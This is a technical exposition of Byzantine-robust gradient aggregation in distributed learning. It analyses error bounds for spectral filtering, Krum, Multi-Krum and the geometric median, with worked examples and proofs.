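Guessing one attacker too few was disastrous, even though the attack was very crude. Guessing too many lost about two points when the workers had similar data, but 22 points when their data differed and nobody was attacking. With f̂ = 7, the rule keeps only the two middle values of the sixteen, which makes it the coordinate-wise median.

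With uneven data and f̂ = 4, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none, although the lower bound on κ is higher with four. A likely reason is that the attackers' noise produced some of the extreme values, so the rule trimmed fewer honest ones. The bound describes the worst attack, and random noise is far from the worst.

### A rare, very large gradient

Karimireddy and colleagues conclude from Theorem III that Definition C is the "tightest notion" of a robust aggregation rule possible. This is true up to a constant if the server knows only ρ² about the honest vectors. If the server can assume more, the limit may be lower.

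The two-world proof relies on rare, very large honest gradients. Their size, ρ/√δ, is more than 30 times ρ when δ = 0.001. A value a that occurs with probability about δ shifts the mean by δa and adds about δa² to the variance. If the variance is at most σ², a can be as large as σ/√δ. At that maximum, the squared shift δ²a² is δσ².

Suppose the honest gradients also have bounded fourth moments, meaning that the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean is at most a constant times σ⁴. The rare value adds δa⁴ to this average, so a is at most of order σ/δ^(1/4), and the squared shift falls to order δ^(3/2)σ². Lai and colleagues prove the matching lower bound with essentially this example. For Gaussian noise, where values this extreme practically never occur, their lower bound is of order δ²σ².

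| Assumption about honest noise on a line | Lower limit on squared error, up to constants | With δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance only | δσ² | 0.01σ² |
| Bounded fourth moments | δ^(3/2)σ² | 0.001σ² |
| Gaussian | δ²σ² | 0.0001σ² |

These assumptions matter more when attackers are rarer, and whether they are reasonable depends on the task. Karimireddy and colleagues cite evidence that gradient noise is nearly Gaussian in standard image recognition with large mini-batches, but has heavy tails in language tasks and with unbalanced data. Assuming only bounded variance seems right for a standard that should apply to all of these, though it means accepting the bound in the first row.

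### Total and directional variance

A second weakness of "tightest" comes from how ρ² adds up spread across directions. Gradients have d coordinates, one for each parameter. For any unit vector v, we can project the honest gradients onto v and take the variance of the resulting numbers. We write λ for the largest such variance over all v. The total variance σ² is the sum of the variances along d perpendicular directions, so it lies between λ and dλ. If the honest vectors are identically distributed, ρ² is at least 2σ².

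In the two-world example, all the vectors lie on a line, so λ = σ². The proof therefore also shows that no rule can beat an error of order δλ. But it leaves open whether a rule can reach that order when the noise spreads over many directions. If the noise is spread equally over all d directions, δλ is d times smaller than δσ². These are squared distances, so the corresponding distance is √d times smaller.

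Suppose there are 10,000 workers, of whom 1,000 may be Byzantine, and the gradients have 100 independent coordinates, each with variance 1. Then λ = 1, σ² = 100 and ρ² = 200. Definition C permits a squared error of cδρ² = 20c, while δλ is 0.1.

The robustness coefficient κ has the same limitation, because V also sums the variance over all directions. The resulting loss of accuracy can be real. Lai and colleagues give an example in which no direction has a variance above 1, yet the geometric median misses the true mean by a distance of order δ√d.

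### How spectral filtering finds the attackers

In the example with 100 coordinates, a typical honest vector is about √100 = 10 from the mean. If the 1,000 attackers all send the same vector at distance 10, none of them stands out by its distance. Together they shift the average by 0.1 × 10 = 1.

They do show up in the variance, though. When a fraction δ of the vectors sits at distance r from the honest mean in one direction, the variance in that direction rises by about δ(1 − δ)r². Here the increase is 9, on top of the 0.9 that the honest workers contribute. In every direction perpendicular to the shift, the variance is only 0.9.

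The server can compute the direction from the covariance matrix of the received vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the largest variance in any direction, and the corresponding eigenvector gives that direction. Spectral filtering removes or down-weights vectors that lie far out in this direction, and repeats until no direction has a suspiciously large variance.

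This leads to the desired bound. If the remaining variance is at most Cλ in every direction, for some constant C, then a remaining fraction δ of attackers must satisfy δr² ≤ Cλ, roughly. They shift the average by δr, and

(δr)² = δ · δr² ≤ Cδλ.

So the attackers can do little damage unless they move far enough from the honest vectors to be detected. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) states the general principle that if the weights remove only a small part of the data and the weighted covariance has a small largest eigenvalue, the weighted mean is close to the true one. This requires the honest sample to be "stable", meaning roughly that discarding a few honest vectors does not change its mean or covariance much.

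### The 2016 algorithm

The method that Lai and colleagues published in 2016 is slightly different. Simply following the direction of largest variance can fail, because the attackers can place a few decoys far out on both sides of the mean. The decoys inflate the variance in their own direction while the remaining attackers shift the average in another. The algorithm therefore keeps half of the directions instead of one:

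1. It discards or down-weights vectors that are far from a rough centre, which limits the effect of decoys.
2. It computes the covariance matrix and splits the space into the half with the largest variances and the half with the smallest.
3. In the half with small variances, where the attackers cannot have caused a large shift, it takes the ordinary average.
4. It repeats the procedure on the other half until one dimension remains, where a median or a trimmed average is enough.

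The resulting squared error is of order δλ log d if the honest distribution has bounded fourth moments and δ is below a fixed constant. Lai and colleagues believed this was the first efficient algorithm to improve on the geometric median's √d. It took a couple of seconds on a laptop to process 5,000 vectors with 500 coordinates.

The main difficulty is that the guarantee needs somewhat more than d/ε² vectors, where ε is a sampling error that adds to δ in the bound. A model with a billion parameters and ε = 0.1 would need over a hundred billion workers.

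### Recent versions for machine learning

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) introduced CAF, one of the newer filters designed for training, which needs to know only an upper bound on f. CAF starts by giving every vector a weight of 1. In each round, it finds the direction of largest weighted variance and reduces each weight in proportion to the vector's squared distance from the weighted mean along that direction, so that the farthest vector's weight drops to zero. It continues while the total weight is at least n − 2f, then returns the weighted mean from the round where the variance along the chosen direction was smallest.

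The method suits this setting because honest workers add random noise to their gradients to protect their data. This noise is equally strong in all directions, so total variance overstates how far from the honest gradients attackers can hide. Gaucher and colleagues cite the CAF paper among those with methods whose error does not depend on the dimension.

Karimireddy and colleagues objected in 2021 that such methods take time quadratic in the number of parameters, and that nobody had shown that the better guarantees improve training. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) addresses both objections with a filter called RandEigen. The filter estimates the top eigenvector with a fast randomised procedure and stops when the largest variance no longer changes much, so the server does not need to know the honest variance beforehand. Its running time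 grows roughly in proportion to nd, the size of the input. It was about 15 times faster than earlier filtering for 1,000 coordinates and more than 300 times faster above 8,000. In tests, RandEigen countered ten attacks, and it reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points when there was no attack.

The theory behind RandEigen assumes that fewer than one in twelve vectors are corrupt, although the experiments went up to one in five. It also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the server's random numbers, whereas the threat model of Chen and colleagues explicitly allows the attacker to do so. The published bound on the distance is a constant times √λ, up to logarithmic factors, with no factor of √δ, so it does not guarantee a smaller error when attackers are rarer, which is the main requirement of Definition C.

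### How much a server can gain

Lee and colleagues contrast their bound with the factor of √d for medians and trimmed means, and point out that d typically exceeds 2³⁰ (about a billion). *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026), which studies training without a central server, also puts the difference between coordinate-wise rules and filtering at √d. Taken at face value, this factor would make a median tens of thousands of times less accurate.

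With a realistic number of workers, the difference is much smaller. The deviations of m honest vectors from their average span at most m − 1 dimensions, however many parameters the model has, so their total variance V is at most (m − 1) times their largest directional variance. Ignoring the rules' constants, switching from total to directional variance with 90 honest workers improves the guarantee by a factor of at most 89 in squared distance, or about 9 in distance. The improvement can reach a factor of d only if there are more workers than parameters, as in the statistical setting that Lai and colleagues studied.

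When there are few workers, the server can use the n × n matrix of dot products between the centred vectors instead of the full d × d covariance matrix. This matrix is much smaller and has the same non-zero eigenvalues, up to scaling. With a hundred workers, filtering is then practical even for large models.

A directional guarantee is also not automatically stronger than Definition C. Lai and colleagues' bound holds with high probability, and *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* notes that most related results hold only with constant probability. Definition C limits the expected error, which can be large even if very bad outputs are rare. If honest gradients differ mainly along one line, for example because two groups of workers have different data, total and directional variance are nearly the same, so filtering gives no better guarantee.

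## Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum is the oldest of the three rules. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan of the late eighth century who attacked the Byzantine Empire. Krum always outputs one of its inputs, and most of its strengths and weaknesses follow from that.

### The score

The server scores each worker i by adding up the squared distances from xᵢ to the n − f − 2 other vectors closest to it. Krum returns the vector of the worker with the lowest score, breaking ties in favor of the smallest worker identifier.

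Suppose six workers send vectors with two coordinates and the server allows for one attacker. Then n − f − 2 = 3, so each score is the sum of three distances. Workers A to E are honest and F is Byzantine.

| Worker | Vector | Three smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 2, 4, 4 | 10 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2, 4, 8 | 14 |
| C | (0, 2) | 2, 4, 8 | 14 |
| D | (1, 1) | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
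| E | (3, 3) | 8, 10, 10 | 28 |
| F | (10, 0) | 58, 64, 82 | 204 |

Krum returns D's vector, (1, 1). The honest average is (1.2, 1.2), so the squared error is 0.08. The plain average of all six vectors has a squared error of about 2.2.

F can cause a larger error by sending (0.5, 0.5). Its score is then 3.5 and D's falls to 4.5, so Krum returns F's vector and the squared error rises to 0.98. To be selected, however, F had to place its vector among the honest ones.

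The restriction to near neighbours is essential because two attackers could together defeat a rule that scored each vector by its distances to all the others. Suppose eight honest workers send 0, one attacker sends 1,000, and the second attacker sends 111.1, the average of all ten numbers. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so the rule selects the second attacker's number. The attackers can move the selected value as far from 0 as they like if the first sends a larger number and the second sends the new average.

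*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) explains why the score uses exactly n − f − 2 neighbours. An honest worker is guaranteed only n − f − 1 other honest workers. Because its score includes one fewer vector than that, at least one other honest vector is left out, and every included vector, Byzantine or not, is at least as close as that one. Distances between honest vectors therefore bound every honest worker's score from above.

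Computing the scores requires n(n − 1)/2 distances, or 4,950 for 100 workers, and each distance takes time proportional to the number of parameters d. With sorting, the total time is of order n²(d + log n). For 100 workers, this is about 50 times as much computation as averaging, but far less than searching every group of n − f vectors for the most compact one, a method Blanchard and colleagues also considered.

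### The original guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum is (α,f)-Byzantine resilient. Let g be the true gradient, and suppose the honest workers send independent vectors with expectation g and total variance σ². An aggregation rule with output x̂ has this property if, whatever the f Byzantine workers send,

E[x̂] · g ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0,

and if the second, third and fourth moments of x̂ stay within some fixed combination of the moments of an honest gradient. The angle α has to be less than 90 degrees. The inequality ensures that an average step goes downhill, and the moment condition prevents occasional huge steps from undoing the progress.

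Krum satisfies both conditions if 2f + 2 < n and ησ < ‖g‖, where

η² = 2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2)).

For n = 100 and f = 10, η is about 20.8, so the true gradient must be more than 20 times as long as the typical noise in one worker's gradient. If the noise starts out as large as the gradient, each worker needs mini-batches more than 430 times as large to meet this condition. The condition also fails near any minimum, because g shrinks to zero there while the noise usually does not. So Blanchard and colleagues prove only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, under further assumptions on the loss and the step sizes. They left open whether a smaller η would suffice.

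Even where the theorem applies, it implies little about the output's distance from x̄. The inequality concerns the expected output, so it permits large errors that cancel on average. It also sets no upper limit on the output's length. If a server multiplied Krum's output by ten, the new rule would still be (α,f)-Byzantine resilient with the same α, since the moment condition allows any constants, but its output would usually be far from the honest average.

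### One input, no averaging

Suppose all the workers are honest and their gradients differ from g by Gaussian noise with the same variance in each of d coordinates. Then ρ² = 2σ², as before.

The squared distance of one worker's gradient from the true gradient g is a sum of d independent terms. Its expectation is σ² and its standard deviation is σ²√(2/d), or about 0.14% of σ² for a million parameters. So practically every worker's vector lies at a squared distance of about σ² = ρ²/2 from g. With many workers, x̄ is very close to g, so the distances from x̄ are nearly the same, and the closest of a hundred vectors is hardly closer than the farthest.

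Krum has to return one of the vectors the workers sent, so its squared error is about ρ²/2 whichever it picks. The criterion then requires c to be at least about 1/(2δ), as in the example with +1 and −1. Adding workers does not help. This argument does not apply to the two medians, because they can return points that no worker sent.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that Krum could need up to n times as many steps as averaging when nobody is attacking. The extreme case occurs when gradient noise alone limits progress.

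### Krum in one dimension

The argument depends on the number of dimensions. On a line, a large sample from a smooth distribution usually contains points very close to the mean, and Krum can find them. If f = 0 and the score includes all n vectors, the score of a vector x is

Σ ‖x − xⱼ‖² = n(‖x − x̄‖² + V),

where V is the empirical variance. The lowest score belongs to the input closest to x̄. The original version leaves out each vector's farthest neighbour even when f = 0, but for a distribution with finite variance the effect disappears as n grows.

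This matters for an example in the 2021 paper by Karimireddy and colleagues, in which honest gradients have the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1. This density has a long right tail, with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. They conclude that the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all miss the true optimum, even with infinitely many samples. This is wrong for Krum with f = 0, because its output approaches 1.5.

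If the server allows for a positive fraction δ of attackers, Krum does have a lasting bias here. Each score leaves out the farthest vectors, and for candidates near the centre these are the top fraction δ of the distribution. With many honest workers, the output approaches the mean of what remains,

1.5 · (1 − δ^(2/3)) / (1 − δ).

This is 1.31 for δ = 0.1 and 1.44 for δ = 0.01. The squared errors are about 0.037 and 0.003. Since ρ² = 1.5, the criterion permits 0.15c and 0.015c, so c = 0.25 is enough for these and every other δ below one half. Krum therefore satisfies the criterion on the skewed distribution, while the medians fail it because their error stays the same as δ shrinks. Karimireddy and colleagues' general conclusion about Krum still holds, because in the example with +1 and −1, Krum has no input near the mean to choose.

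### How far Krum can be from the honest average

Allouah and colleagues bound Krum's error by proving that κ ≤ 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) for a slightly different version of the rule, in which each score covers the n − f nearest vectors, including the worker's own. This version tolerates any f below n/2.

1. **The winner's score is low.** Let S be the set of n − f honest workers. The score of an honest worker j is at most Σ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² over all i in S, because the score uses the n − f *nearest* vectors. The mean squared distance between pairs in S is 2V, so the honest scores average at most 2(n − f)V. The winning score is no higher than that average.
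2. **The winner has honest neighbours.** The winner's n − f nearest vectors and the n − f honest ones overlap in at least n − 2f places. For each shared vector xᵢ, ‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ 2‖x̂ − xᵢ‖² + 2‖xᵢ − x̄‖². Adding this up over the shared vectors gives (n − 2f)‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ 2 · 2(n − f)V + 2(n − f)V = 6(n − f)V.

Step 2 splits the distance into two parts and gives each a weight of 2. In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues chose better weights, which reduced the constant from 6 to (√2 + 1)², about 5.83.

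Let κ* denote a rule's robustness coefficient. Any single set of inputs gives a lower bound on κ*, while an upper bound needs a proof that covers all inputs. For Krum with n = 100 and f = 10, κ* is between about 1.20 and 6.56. The lower bound comes from the inputs of zeros and ones discussed earlier.

Many dimensions allow a slightly worse attack. Let the n − f honest vectors all be equally far from each other, as high-dimensional Gaussian noise nearly makes them. The f attackers all send the same vector b, at a squared distance T² from x̄ and at a right angle to the honest deviations. The attackers' distances from each other are zero, and each honest vector is at a squared distance of T² + V from b, so an attacker's score is (n − 2f)(T² + V). An honest score is 2(n − f)V. Krum returns b whenever

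T² < V · n/(n − 2f),

so κ* is at least n/(n − 2f), which is 1.25 for n = 100 and f = 10.

The direction of the error is the more serious problem. Without an attacker, Krum's error in the Gaussian example is roughly as large, but its direction changes from round to round, so it partly cancels over time. Attackers can keep the direction the same throughout training. They can also concentrate the whole deviation in one coordinate, where an honest vector's noise is only about σ/√d. They can therefore exceed that noise by a factor of about √d and still have their vector selected. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe this √d margin as a weakness of all rules that select by distance. The rule they recommend, multi-Bulyan, adds a coordinate-by-coordinate step to limit this margin, but requires n ≥ 4f + 3.

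Krum's one practical advantage is that it is not very sensitive to a wrong guess f̂ of the number of attackers, provided the guess is not too low. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that Krum's coefficient satisfies κ ≤ 6(n − f)/(n − f − f̂). With 100 workers and one attacker, raising f̂ from 1 to 20 increases this bound only from about 6.1 to 7.5. This advantage is limited because Krum's coefficient is already high with the right guess.

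### Averaging the best-scored inputs

The obvious remedy is to average several inputs with low scores, as Blanchard and colleagues suggested in 2017. In their version, the server runs Krum, sets the winner aside, and repeats on the remaining vectors until it has m vectors to average. This takes about m times as long as Krum. They also mentioned a faster version that computes the scores once and averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, but they left its resilience as an open question. Most papers now call this faster version Multi-Krum.

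Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *AGGREGATHOR* (2019) that training with Multi-Krum still converges to a flat region despite f attackers, for m up to n − f − 2. They built the rule into TensorFlow and measured a 19% overhead over ordinary training. Bareilles and colleagues cite later papers in which practitioners prefer Multi-Krum to Krum.

With m = n − f = 5 in the six-worker example, Multi-Krum leaves out F and returns the exact honest average if F sends (10, 0). If F sends (0.5, 0.5), E has the highest score, so the rule leaves out E, an honest outlier, and averages F's Byzantine vector with the other four honest vectors. The output is (0.7, 0.7), with a squared error of 0.5, about half of Krum's 0.98.

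With more workers, such a swap matters less. In the high-dimensional attack above, with n = 100 and f = 10, Krum's squared error can reach 1.25V. Multi-Krum with m = 90 selects all ten Byzantine vectors but averages them with 80 honest ones, so its squared error is only about 0.017V.

Other inputs are worse for Multi-Krum. Bareilles and colleagues let f honest workers send −1, the other n − 2f honest workers send 0, and the f attackers send slightly less than 1. If n > 3f, the zeros have the lowest scores and the attackers come next, because they are a little closer to the zeros than the workers at −1 are. Multi-Krum with m = n − f therefore keeps all the attackers and drops the honest workers who sent −1. The honest average is −f/(n − f), and the output is almost exactly f/(n − f). Dividing the squared error by V gives

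κ* ≥ 4f/(n − 2f),

four times the limit for all rules. For n = 100 and f = 10 this is 0.5.

Multi-Krum's upper bound on κ for the same case is 2.62, well below Krum's. But as f/n falls towards zero, the bound approaches 1 instead of 0. The criterion requires κ to shrink in proportion to f/n, so this bound alone doesn't show whether Multi-Krum meets it.

### Why Multi-Krum passes

The bound stays near 1 because the proof estimates each selected honest vector's deviation from x̄ separately, without using the fact that the deviations of all honest vectors sum to zero. A short argument that uses this cancellation gives a bound of the right order.

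Suppose the server computes scores over the n − f nearest vectors and selects m = n − f vectors. Since there are also n − f honest vectors, the number of Byzantine vectors it selects equals the number of honest vectors it leaves out, which is at most f. We can therefore pair each selected Byzantine vector b with a different unselected honest vector h.

**Cancel what the two averages share.** The selected honest vectors appear in both the output and the honest average. What remains is

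(n − f)(x̂ − x̄) = Σ (b − x̄) − Σ (h − x̄),

with at most 2f terms on the right. The squared length of a sum of k vectors is at most k times the sum of their squared lengths. Writing B for the sum of all ‖b − x̄‖² and H for the sum of all ‖h − x̄‖², we get

‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ 2f(B + H)/(n − f)².

The vectors h are honest, so H is at most (n − f)V. Only B still needs a bound.

The server selected b over h, so b's score is no higher than h's. The score of h is at most the sum of its squared distances from the honest vectors, which equals (n − f)(‖h − x̄‖² + V).

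**Turn the score into a distance.** As in the proof for Krum, at least n − 2f of b's nearest vectors are honest, so

(n − 2f)‖b − x̄‖² ≤ 2 · (score of b) + 2(n − f)V.

Inserting the bound on the score and adding up over all pairs gives

(n − 2f)B ≤ 2(n − f)(H + 2fV) ≤ 2(n − f)(n + f)V.

**Put the bounds together.** Substituting for B and H in the first inequality gives

κ* ≤ (2f/(n − f)) · (1 + 2(n + f)/(n − 2f)).

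For small f/n, κ is about 6f/n, compared with a lower bound of about 4f/n. The conversion c = κn/(2f) gives c ≈ 3 when attackers are rare, 4.2 at δ = 0.1 and 6.25 at δ = 0.2. Because c depends only on δ and not on n, Multi-Krum with m = n − f meets the criterion for any δmax below one half, such as δmax = 0.2 with c = 6.25.

The table compares the bounds on κ* for 100 workers. The columns for Multi-Krum use m = n − f.

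| Byzantine workers f | Krum, Bareilles and colleagues' range | Multi-Krum, at least | Multi-Krum, at most (Bareilles and colleagues) | Multi-Krum, at most (pairing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 to 5.89 | 0.04 | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.20 to 6.56 | 0.50 | 2.62 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1.58 to 7.77 | 1.33 | 4.43 | 2.50 |

With one attacker, Multi-Krum's coefficient is at least 15 times smaller than Krum's. With 20 attackers, the ranges for the two coefficients overlap, so the bounds no longer prove that Multi-Krum is better. The pairing bound is the tighter of the two upper bounds until f reaches 36, after which Bareilles and colleagues' bound is tighter.

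### The earlier published version

The idea of matching selected vectors with honest ones is not new. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses it to prove that Multi-Krum with m = n − f satisfies

‖x̂ − x̄‖ ≤ (f/(n − f)) · (1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f))) · D,

where D is the largest distance between any two honest vectors. Bareilles and colleagues describe their 2026 result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. It may be the first explicit bound on κ*, but the 2022 result already limits the error in every round, and it has the factor f/n that the 2026 upper bound lacks.

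The 2022 bound is not quite enough for the criterion, though, because it uses the largest distance instead of an average one. If two honest workers are far from the rest in opposite directions, D² can be as large as 2(n − f)V. The resulting bound on κ is of order f²/n, so it grows with the number of workers at a fixed Byzantine fraction. With 100 workers, it is 0.08 for one attacker, which is close to the pairing bound, but 9.4 for ten. Comparing each Byzantine vector's score with that of its own honest partner avoids this problem, because the squared distances of all the partners from x̄ add up to at most (n − f)V.

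### How many inputs to average

The result depends on m being close to n − f; averaging a fixed share of the inputs is not enough. Suppose all the workers are honest, 60% send 0 and 40% send 1, and the server averages the half with the lowest scores. The zeros score lower because they have more identical neighbours, so the output is 0, while the honest average is 0.4. The squared error is 0.16 however many workers there are. With 1,000 workers and a server that allows for one attacker, c would have to be at least 160.

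In the 2022 bound, the factor f/(n − f) becomes (n − m)/(n − f) for general m between f and n − f, so each additional vector omitted adds 1/(n − f). The largest m that Damaskinos and colleagues allow is n − f − 2, which replaces f with f + 2 in the numerator. This is a small change unless f is very small. When f = 0, Multi-Krum returns the plain average that the criterion requires only if m = n − f.

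## The geometric median

Unlike Krum, the geometric median can return a point that no worker sent. It is the vector x̂ that makes the sum of distances

Σ ‖x̂ − xᵢ‖

as small as possible, where the sum covers all n received vectors. The plain average minimises the sum of *squared* distances instead. Minsker and Strawn (2023), in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, trace the idea back to Fermat and Torricelli, and note that the minimum is unique unless all the points lie on one line.

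### The balance condition

If x̂ moves a small step straight towards an input, its distance to that input falls by the length of the step, whether the input is one unit away or a thousand. Every input therefore pulls equally hard, and at the minimum the pulls cancel:

Σ (xᵢ − x̂) / ‖xᵢ − x̂‖ = 0.

Each term is a vector of length 1. For the average, the condition is Σ (xᵢ − x̂) = 0, so an input's influence grows with its distance from x̂.

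Suppose ten honest workers send (−1, 0), ten others send (1, 0), and ten Byzantine workers send (0, 1000). The plain average is about (0, 333). The geometric median is about (0, 0.58), because from that point the three groups lie in directions 120 degrees apart. If the Byzantine workers send (0, 2) instead, the median stays the same because those directions don't change.

The attackers still have some influence, since every honest worker sent 0 in the second coordinate. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) uses this kind of triangle to prove that the output can lie outside the convex hull of the honest vectors, the smallest convex region containing them all.

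The condition changes slightly if x̂ coincides with k of the inputs. Moving x̂ in any direction increases its distance to each of those k inputs, so x̂ is the median if the unit vectors pointing from it to the other inputs add up to a vector of length at most k. It follows that if more than half of the inputs coincide, the median is exactly their common value.

In the six-worker example from the Krum section, the median is D's vector, (1, 1). The pulls of A and E on D cancel, as do those of B and C. That leaves F's pull of 1, which would have to be greater than 1 to move the median away from D. The output is therefore (1, 1) whatever F sends, whereas F could push Krum's squared error to 0.98. The median's squared error is 0.08, and it stays at 0.08 even if F sends nothing.

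### Computing it

No general formula gives the geometric median, so the server has to approximate it. Weiszfeld's classical algorithm treats the distances in the balance condition as fixed, solves for x̂, and repeats. Pillutla and colleagues use a smoothed version:

1. Start from a point z, such as the plain average.
2. Give each input the weight 1/max(ν, ‖z − xᵢ‖), where ν is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero.
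3. Replace z with the weighted average of the inputs, and return to step 2.

In the six-worker example, with F at (10, 0), the plain average is (2.67, 1.00), with a squared error of about 2.2. Starting from there, one step moves z to (1.84, 1.01), and two more move it to (1.39, 0.93), where the squared error is 0.11.

Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five steps usually gave a good solution, and they used three in their training experiments, with ν = 10⁻⁶. Each step is a weighted average, so a secure aggregation protocol can carry it out without revealing individual vectors. A server that sees the vectors can compute the weights itself, but under secure aggregation the devices have to compute their own weights honestly, which explains the milder threat model.

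Stopping early leaves the exact median's location somewhat uncertain, because the sum of distances can be nearly flat around its minimum. Minsker and Strawn derive a stopping test from the size of this sum's gradient. Passing the test guarantees that z lies within a chosen distance of the exact median.

The algorithm does not use f, so a wrong guess at the number of attackers cannot harm the result. But an operator who expects very few attackers cannot adjust the rule to bring it closer to the average.

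### A minority that has no influence

The geometric median fails in the same way as a Multi-Krum that averages only half of its inputs. If every worker is honest and independently sends 0 with probability 0.6 or 1 with probability 0.4, then with many workers the median is 0, the average is close to 0.4 and the squared error is about 0.16. Two workers differ with probability 2 · 0.6 · 0.4, so ρ² = 0.48. The criterion requires 0.16 ≤ c · δ · 0.48, or

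c ≥ 1/(3δ).

This is 33 for δ = 0.01 and 333 for δ = 0.001, so no constant is enough.

The required c is a little lower than in the example with +1 and −1, but the effect on training is worse. In that example the majority changes at random from round to round, so the errors tend to cancel, whereas here the output is practically always 0. Suppose a model has one parameter w and the loss ½(w − z)², where z is 0 or 1 with the same probabilities as before. The average loss is lowest at w = 0.4, and ordinary SGD with shrinking steps ends up there. The gradients are w − z and their median is w, so training with the median drives w to 0. Karimireddy and colleagues state in their Theorem I that there are simple convex problems on which ordinary distributed SGD converges to the optimum but none of the three rules does, for any number of workers and even without attackers.

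An aggregator has to ignore some minorities, because a fraction δ of the workers could consist entirely of attackers. If a share p < 1/2 of the honest workers sends 1, the same calculation gives c ≥ p/(2δ(1 − p)), which is only about 0.5 for p = δ. The geometric median fails because it also ignores a minority of 40% when the server only has to tolerate 1% attackers.

### A skewed distribution

The median can fail the criterion even when the inputs don't form separate groups. Karimireddy and colleagues' skewed density, 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, has a single peak. A value exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so the median is the cube root of 2, about 1.26, while the mean is 1.5. The squared gap is 0.058, and ρ² = 1.5, so the criterion requires c to be at least about 0.038/δ. This bound is weaker than the one in the 60/40 example, but it still rules out any constant c because it grows without limit as δ approaches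 zero.

The table gives the expected squared distance from the true mean of 1.5 when all workers are honest.

| Workers | Median | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| 101 | 0.058 | 0.0074 |
| 1,001 | 0.058 | 0.00075 |

With eleven workers, the median is a slightly better estimate than the average, because rare large values make the average noisy. As the number of workers grows, the average keeps improving, while the median settles at 1.26. In the one-parameter problem above, with z drawn from this density, training with the median would end near 1.26 instead of 1.5.

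### Why the error stays bounded

The proof of Allouah and colleagues' upper bound on the geometric median's κ uses little more than the triangle inequality. Let S be the set of n − f honest workers.

**Compare distances from x̂ and from x̄.** For each honest worker,

‖x̂ − xᵢ‖ ≥ ‖x̂ − x̄‖ − ‖xᵢ − x̄‖,

and for each Byzantine worker,

‖x̂ − xᵢ‖ ≥ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖ − ‖x̂ − x̄‖.

Adding up all n inequalities shows that the sum of distances from x̂ is at least

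(n − 2f)‖x̂ − x̄‖ + Σ_Byz ‖xᵢ − x̄‖ − Σ_S ‖xᵢ − x̄‖,

where Σ_Byz covers the f Byzantine workers.

**Use the definition of the median.** The sum of distances from x̂ is no larger than the sum from any other point, including x̄. The latter is Σ_S ‖xᵢ − x̄‖ + Σ_Byz ‖xᵢ − x̄‖. The Byzantine terms appear on both sides and cancel, however large they are. What remains is

‖x̂ − x̄‖ ≤ (2/(n − 2f)) · Σ_S ‖xᵢ − x̄‖.

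**Convert to variance.** The mean of the honest distances is at most the square root of their mean square, √V, so the sum is at most (n − f)√V. Squaring gives

κ ≤ 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))² = 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))².

Two papers use the bound before squaring, which compares the error with the honest vectors' mean distance from x̄. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) covers losses whose curvature may grow with the gradient, and *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) adapts a training method that orthogonalises momentum matrices. In both, the mean distance is multiplied by 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ), which approaches 2 instead of 0 as δ shrinks. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* also bounds the effect of computing the median only approximately, but does not claim the exact guarantee for the fast version in its experiments.

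### A nearly exact coefficient

The factor of 4 is unnecessary. *Weight for Robustness* (2025), which studies workers that report at different times and carry different weights, starts from a sharper inequality. The vector x̂ − x̄ is the average of x̂ − xᵢ over the honest workers, so its length is at most the average of ‖x̂ − xᵢ‖. By the definition of the median, moving from x̄ to x̂ can increase the honest workers' total distance only by as much as it reduces the Byzantine workers' total, which is at most f‖x̂ − x̄‖. Hence

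‖x̂ − x̄‖ ≤ √V + (f/(n − f)) · ‖x̂ − x̄‖,

and solving for ‖x̂ − x̄‖ gives κ ≤ (1 + f/(n − 2f))².

This is close to the best possible for any rule that withstands every minority of attackers without knowing f. With 100 workers, such a rule must withstand 49 attackers, so the lower bound for a rule configured for f̂ attackers, κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂), gives κ ≥ 49/(51 − f).

| Byzantine workers f | Any such rule, at least | Geometric median, at most | Allouah and colleagues' bound |
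|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 4.08 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 5.06 |
| 20 | 1.58 | 1.78 | 7.11 |

The geometric median is therefore within about 13% of the optimum for such rules in all three rows. Its coefficient is large at f = 1 because the same rule must also withstand 49 attackers without being set for a particular number. If the server sets Multi-Krum for one attacker, its coefficient is at most 0.06, but it loses its guarantee if a second attacker joins.

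### When the noise is symmetric

If the honest vectors are distributed symmetrically around their mean, the geometric median of the distribution equals the mean, because the pulls from opposite sides cancel there. Larger mini-batches make sampling noise more symmetric, because averages of many independent draws are nearly Gaussian. In the 60/40 example, if each worker averages ten draws instead of sending one, the median number of ones in ten draws is 4, so with many workers the output is 0.4, the true mean. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore accept that the median rules and Krum may suffice for standard image recognition with large batches.

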